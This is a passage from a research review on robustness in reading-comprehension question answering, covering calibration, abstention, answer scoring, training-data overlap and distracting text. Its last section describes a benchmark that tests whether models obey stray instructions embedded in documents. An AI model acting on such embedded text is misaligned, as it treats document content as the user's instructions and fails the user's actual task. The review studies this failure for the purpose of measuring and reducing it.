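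Ye and Durrett found that calibrators trained on AddSent didn't transfer to TriviaQA or HotpotQA when tested on those datasets alone, and calibrators trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA didn't transfer to AddSent. When the test sets also included SQuAD questions, both kinds of calibrator beat MaxProb on every combination, which again suggests that much of what transfers is the correction of confidence between sources.

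### Limits of a calibrator

A calibrator does not change the model's answers. Kamath and colleagues' BERT model answered 18% of SearchQA questions correctly, so even a perfect calibrator could only help users avoid the wrong answers to the other 82%. Improving the answers requires a better model or more suitable training data.

A calibrator also needs labelled questions from outside SQuAD, and a small number may not be enough. With 100 target examples, Ye and Durrett found that a calibrator using Kamath and colleagues' features did worse than MaxProb on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. If a company has questions from the text it cares about, it may do better to train the answering model on them. Kamath and colleagues got an AUC of 16.4 this way, compared with 17.9 for a calibrator trained on the same data (lower is better). A calibrator is more useful when the company can't retrain the model or can't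 predict what people will ask.

Choosing the threshold is a further difficulty. The coverage figures above use the best threshold for each test, which requires knowing which answers are right. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, set it from a separate sample of $n$ marked questions. For a target error rate $\alpha$, they look for the lowest threshold at which

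$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i(E_i-\alpha) + \frac{1-\alpha}{n+1} \le 0$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the system would answer question $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if that answer is wrong. With a target of 15%, each wrong answer adds 0.85 to the sum and each right one subtracts 0.15, so the system needs about six right answers for every wrong one. The last term is a small safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

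On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about passages, the method kept 46.2% of the answers from two language models, with an error rate of 14.3%. Its guarantee holds only approximately for finite samples and applies only if the sample and the new questions come from the same source, so it does not cover a threshold set on SQuAD and then used on product reviews.

### Abstention in newer language models

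Recent research mostly concerns language models that write their answers and can reply that the passage doesn't contain one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 24%. Developers have since replaced tested models such as GPT-4o and o1, so current models may do better. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from scale or longer reasoning, but concluded that models can learn selective refusal through training. *GRACE* (2026) describes such training, using a balanced mixture of questions with sufficient and insufficient evidence. Unlike adding a separate calibrator, this changes the answering model itself.

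A language model's internal activations may also indicate that a question is unanswerable, even when its answer doesn't. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) averaged a model's activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones. The difference is a direction, and the further a new question's activations lie along it, the more likely the question is to be unanswerable. They built the detector on one of four datasets, which included SQuAD 2.0, and tested it on the others. The share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. The best threshold still differed between datasets, and resetting it with labeled questions from the new dataset improved the results.

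A model that reliably abstains when the answer is missing may still answer from false evidence. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small language models five passages for each question and told them to abstain if the information was insufficient. When no passage contained the answer, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage contained a plausible false answer in place of the correct one, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the false one.

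This requires more than SQuAD does. In extractive question answering, the replacement would count as correct because the passage supports it, whereas AddSent leaves the true answer in place. Setiawan also compared each answer with the one the model gave without any passages, and made the system abstain if the two conflicted. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

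## Language models that answer from a prompt

A large language model can answer a SQuAD question from a prompt that contains the passage and the question, without fine-tuning on SQuAD. Such a model might not have learned the shortcuts that work well on SQuAD. In tests so far, misleading or irrelevant text still lowers these models' scores. But few of these tests are the ones that SQuAD-trained models failed, and differences in scoring and training data make the two kinds of model hard to compare.

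### Scoring a written reply

A span model can only return words from the passage, but a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. If asked which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, it might write "The Denver Broncos represented the AFC that year." Without the articles, this answer has six words, two of which are in the reference answer "Denver Broncos". Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5 and exact match is 0. The evasive reply "Either the Denver Broncos or the Carolina Panthers" also gets an F1 of 0.5.

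In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eight language models answer questions from HotpotQA, DROP and two similar datasets. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the replies as right or wrong. The average correlation with their verdicts was only 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged the replies against the reference answers, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.85 with the researchers' verdicts.

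Exact match and F1 can also rank language models wrongly on Quoref, a dataset of questions about who or what a passage refers to.

| Model | EM | F1 | Share judged correct by Qwen 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.9 | 31.1 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 45.5 | 62.3 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.6 | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0 | 76.9 | 89.7 |

Gemma 2 leads Mixtral by 45 points on exact match, but the judge's ratings put them at about the same accuracy. Part of the exact-match gap probably comes from the prompt, which asked the models to reason step by step. Asking for the shortest possible answer might have raised Mixtral's score a lot. The judge was good at grading numbers and dates but less reliable on job titles, and Ho and colleagues didn't test it on SQuAD.

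Inclusion match is a simpler alternative that counts a reply as correct if it contains a reference answer. It accepts the full sentence about the Broncos, but also the evasive reply.

### What counts as unfamiliar text

A test is out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD if it differs from SQuAD. A language model, though, is trained on a huge amount of web text, and its developers often don't publish what was in it. Amazon reviews may be no further from its training data than Wikipedia is. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, point out that nobody can be sure which datasets are out-of-distribution for these models. They consider a shift confirmed only when the test uses text published after the developers collected their training data.

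The training text may also contain SQuAD itself, because its training and development questions and answers are public. A model that had memorised them would get an inflated SQuAD score. Memorisation could also hide failures on robustness tests that add a misleading sentence to the passage, because the reference answer stays the same and the model could give it from memory.

No one knows how much of SQuAD these models have memorised. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, studied eight models whose public training data included Wikipedia. They searched that data for later, edited versions of SQuAD 1.1 passages and found exact copies of 0.2% to 4.9% of them, depending on the model. These figures cover only the edited passages, so they don't measure how many of SQuAD's own questions and answers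 the models had seen.

### Scores on SQuAD and three other datasets

Yuan and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between fine-tuned and prompted models. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks. For question answering, it uses SQuAD for training and AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SearchQA as out-of-distribution tests. The table gives F1 scores. The prompts included no worked examples.

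| Model | How it was used | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5 | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 93.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| T5-3B | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 94.4 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | Prompted | 59.0 | 30.2 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | Prompted | 83.7 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 63.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Prompted | 81.2 | 50.5 | 47.7 | 64.4 |

The two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, scored about 30 points lower on AdversarialQA than on SQuAD, and T5-3B scored 37 points lower. Crowdworkers wrote the AdversarialQA questions so that models trained on SQuAD would answer them incorrectly, but the questions are evidently hard for other models too. People score 74 to 79 F1 on them, so part of each model's drop comes from the questions themselves.

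Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models do better on familiar data and that language models prompted with a few worked examples do better on unfamiliar data. For question answering, the second conclusion depends on SearchQA. The fine-tuned T5-3B beat all three prompted models on AdversarialQA and NewsQA, but text-davinci-003 scored 29 points higher than T5-3B on SearchQA. A large language model may be able to answer many of SearchQA's *Jeopardy!* clues without using the search results.

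Adding worked examples from SQuAD to the prompt made little difference to the OpenAI models' scores on AdversarialQA and NewsQA. For example, text-davinci-003 gained 2 points on AdversarialQA, which brought it level with T5-3B, and its NewsQA score stayed the same. LLaMA-7B gained 7 points on AdversarialQA.

F1 penalises prompted models for wordy answers. The choice of datasets puts fine-tuned models at a disadvantage, because Yuan and colleagues favoured datasets for BOSS on which their own fine-tuned models did worst. The models are so close on AdversarialQA that either effect could determine which one scores higher.

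The models in BOSS are also several generations old, and none of the studies described here reports a current model's score on AddSent or on Miller and colleagues' four test sets. Awadalla and colleagues ran prompted models on those four sets in 2022 and found them more robust than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the largest prompted model was OPT-175B, which is also long out of date.

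### Passages changed by Wikipedia's editors

Many SQuAD passages have later versions on Wikipedia that still contain the answer. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with edited versions from Wikipedia's revision history and kept the questions. Most of the edits were meant to improve the article and some were vandalism, but none were meant to mislead a question-answering model.

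Ordinary edits to the passages lowered the F1 of sixteen fine-tuned models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, by at most 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The researchers then built a challenge set of 234 SQuAD 1.1 questions from the edits that did cause errors. All 22 language models they tested on this set did worse on the edited passages, losing 3 to 14 points as scored by inclusion match.

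| Model | Original passages (%) | Edited passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 82.1 | 68.4 |

Some edits that mislead fine-tuned models seem to mislead language models as well, but possible faults in the test questions weaken the evidence. The researchers had people check 210 of the fine-tuned models' failures on SQuAD 2.0, and in 14% of them the edited passage no longer supported the expected answer. If the same share of the challenge set is faulty, about 33 of its questions are affected. GPT-4o's loss amounts to only 17 questions, so faulty questions could account for all of it.

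A better test uses edits that nobody selected for causing errors. When Wu and colleagues made such edits to the passages of AdversarialQA, the scores of 13 language models fell by an average of 11% to 13%, so a model that scored 60 would fall to about 53. All 13 were open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers kept only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the edited passage, but the passage may no longer have supported those answers.

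Where the text was edited mattered more than why. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions that the fine-tuned models got wrong after an edit, compared with 71.5% of those that all the models still got right. Corrections, additions and vandalism were each about equally common in both groups.

Edits may also lower accuracy by making a passage less like the version in the training data. For their eight open models, Wu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each edited passage was to the training text from the same Wikipedia article, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. They left out questions that a model could answer without the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, the models' accuracy fell by about 8 points on average for every 0.1 drop in similarity. People's accuracy did not fall consistently, so questions about the less similar passages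 could still be answered.

The most striking result is on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 answered 71.1% correctly when the similarity was above 0.9, but only 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Random guessing would get about 50%. The score is probably this low because the test excluded questions that the model got right without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first guess would get nearly all of the remaining questions wrong.

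These results fit the idea that language models perform better on text similar to their training data, but they don't prove it. Passages that differ greatly from every version of an article in the training data may also be unusual in other ways. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the original passages and one without, and compare them on the edited versions.

### Distracting text in longer prompts

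The closest equivalent to AddSent for a prompted model is a test that adds plausible but irrelevant paragraphs. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) adds them to questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points when the prompt included four such distractors, although GPT-4 had helped generate the test.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. They asked each question four times: with no distractor, with random documents, with random conversations between other users and a chatbot, and with a "hard negative" (text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard negatives, and a filter removed any that changed the correct answer or gave it away. The table gives each model's average score.

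| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random conversations | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

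The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, comes from the model in the last row. It is misleading because the averages are harmonic means, which give very low scores more weight. This model's score on a test of customer service for a shop fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled its average down. With an arithmetic mean, its average falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by 29% instead of the reported 38%.

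Few of the tasks resemble picking an answer span from a passage. They include competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multiple-choice questions about the model's own attitudes, and customer service with software tools. Most of the distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, whereas a SQuAD passage averages 137 tokens and AddSent adds a single sentence. On most tasks, a model got several attempts at each question and was counted as correct if any of them was right.

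The task closest to reading comprehension is MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 on it without distractors, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with hard negatives. As with AddSent, text that resembled the question lowered the score far more than irrelevant text did. The drop was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 85.0 to 64.3 with the same hard negatives.

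Lee and colleagues also grouped distractors by how similar they were to the question. With more similar distractors, the models wrote longer chains of reasoning and got fewer answers right. Giving the models tools such as a search program improved their scores on clean prompts but lowered their scores when the prompts contained distractors, perhaps because the models relied on whatever the tools returned.

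### Four remedies for distraction

Lee and colleagues compared four ways to make models ignore distractors:

- **Prompting** uses instructions designed to help a model find the relevant information in a long text.
- **Context engineering** uses a language model to revise the prompt repeatedly or to keep notes on what has worked.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce correct answers to questions that come with distractors.
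- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards it for a correct final answer. In a second version, the model also earns a reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt.

These are the average scores with hard negatives. The Qwen models' starting scores differ from those in the previous table, so the results are best compared only within each column.

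| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reward for the source | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Prompting barely helped the Qwen models, and supervised fine-tuning lowered their scores by about a third. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, which would explain why the same kind of training helped BiDAF and ELECTRA on AddSent, since those models only had to do one task. Context engineering didn't noticeably help either, and sometimes removed information that the model needed.

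Reinforcement learning with the extra reward worked best for all three models, but the largest model gained less than 3 points. The DeepSeek model's big gain is again partly due to the harmonic mean, though its score by an ordinary mean also rose substantially, from 26.8 to 42.4.

The researchers used the same procedure to make the hard negatives for training and for testing. They checked that the two sets shared no questions and that their distractors were not very similar in content. But the models could still have learned to recognise a style of distractor, much as BiDAF learned to recognise AddSent's sentences. Hard negatives written by people, or by a different procedure, would make a better test.

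### Stray instructions in the text

Documents often contain leftover notes that look like instructions, such as "Output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow them. Each question in its benchmark, DistractionIF, gives the model a text containing three such notes and a task to do with the text, such as translating it. The model passes only if it does the task correctly and ignores all three notes.

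Following a stray note in the text is a different failure from choosing the wrong span. A model that answers "Jeff Dean" instead of "John Elway" has misjudged which statement answers the question. If a model returns a translation as JSON because of a stray note, it has mistaken part of the text for the user's instructions, though it may have understood every sentence. A SQuAD-trained span model can't make this mistake because it can only return a piece of the passage.

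Model size also affects the two failures differently. When the Qwen3 models answered without step-by-step reasoning, their average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that distractors generally affected the larger ones less, though performance improved little beyond 8 billion. Larger models may be better at telling which facts are relevant, but also more inclined to act on text that looks like a request.

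To look for a cause, Su and colleagues measured each Qwen3 model's perplexity on replies that followed the stray notes and on correct replies that ignored them. Perplexity is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. Replies that followed the notes had 2.24 times the perplexity of correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, the largest Qwen3 model generated the replies that followed the notes, and models closer to it in size may assign a higher probability to its writing whether or not it follows the notes.

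Larger language models don't always do worse. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, generally did better than the open models, though neither always ignored the notes. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters but raised the scores of the three that use only part of their network for each token.

Reinforcement learning helped here too. Training on 2,000 similar examples raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and the text came in the same message. When the task came in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, the pass rate rose from 60.0% to 75.5%, although none of the training examples used that format.
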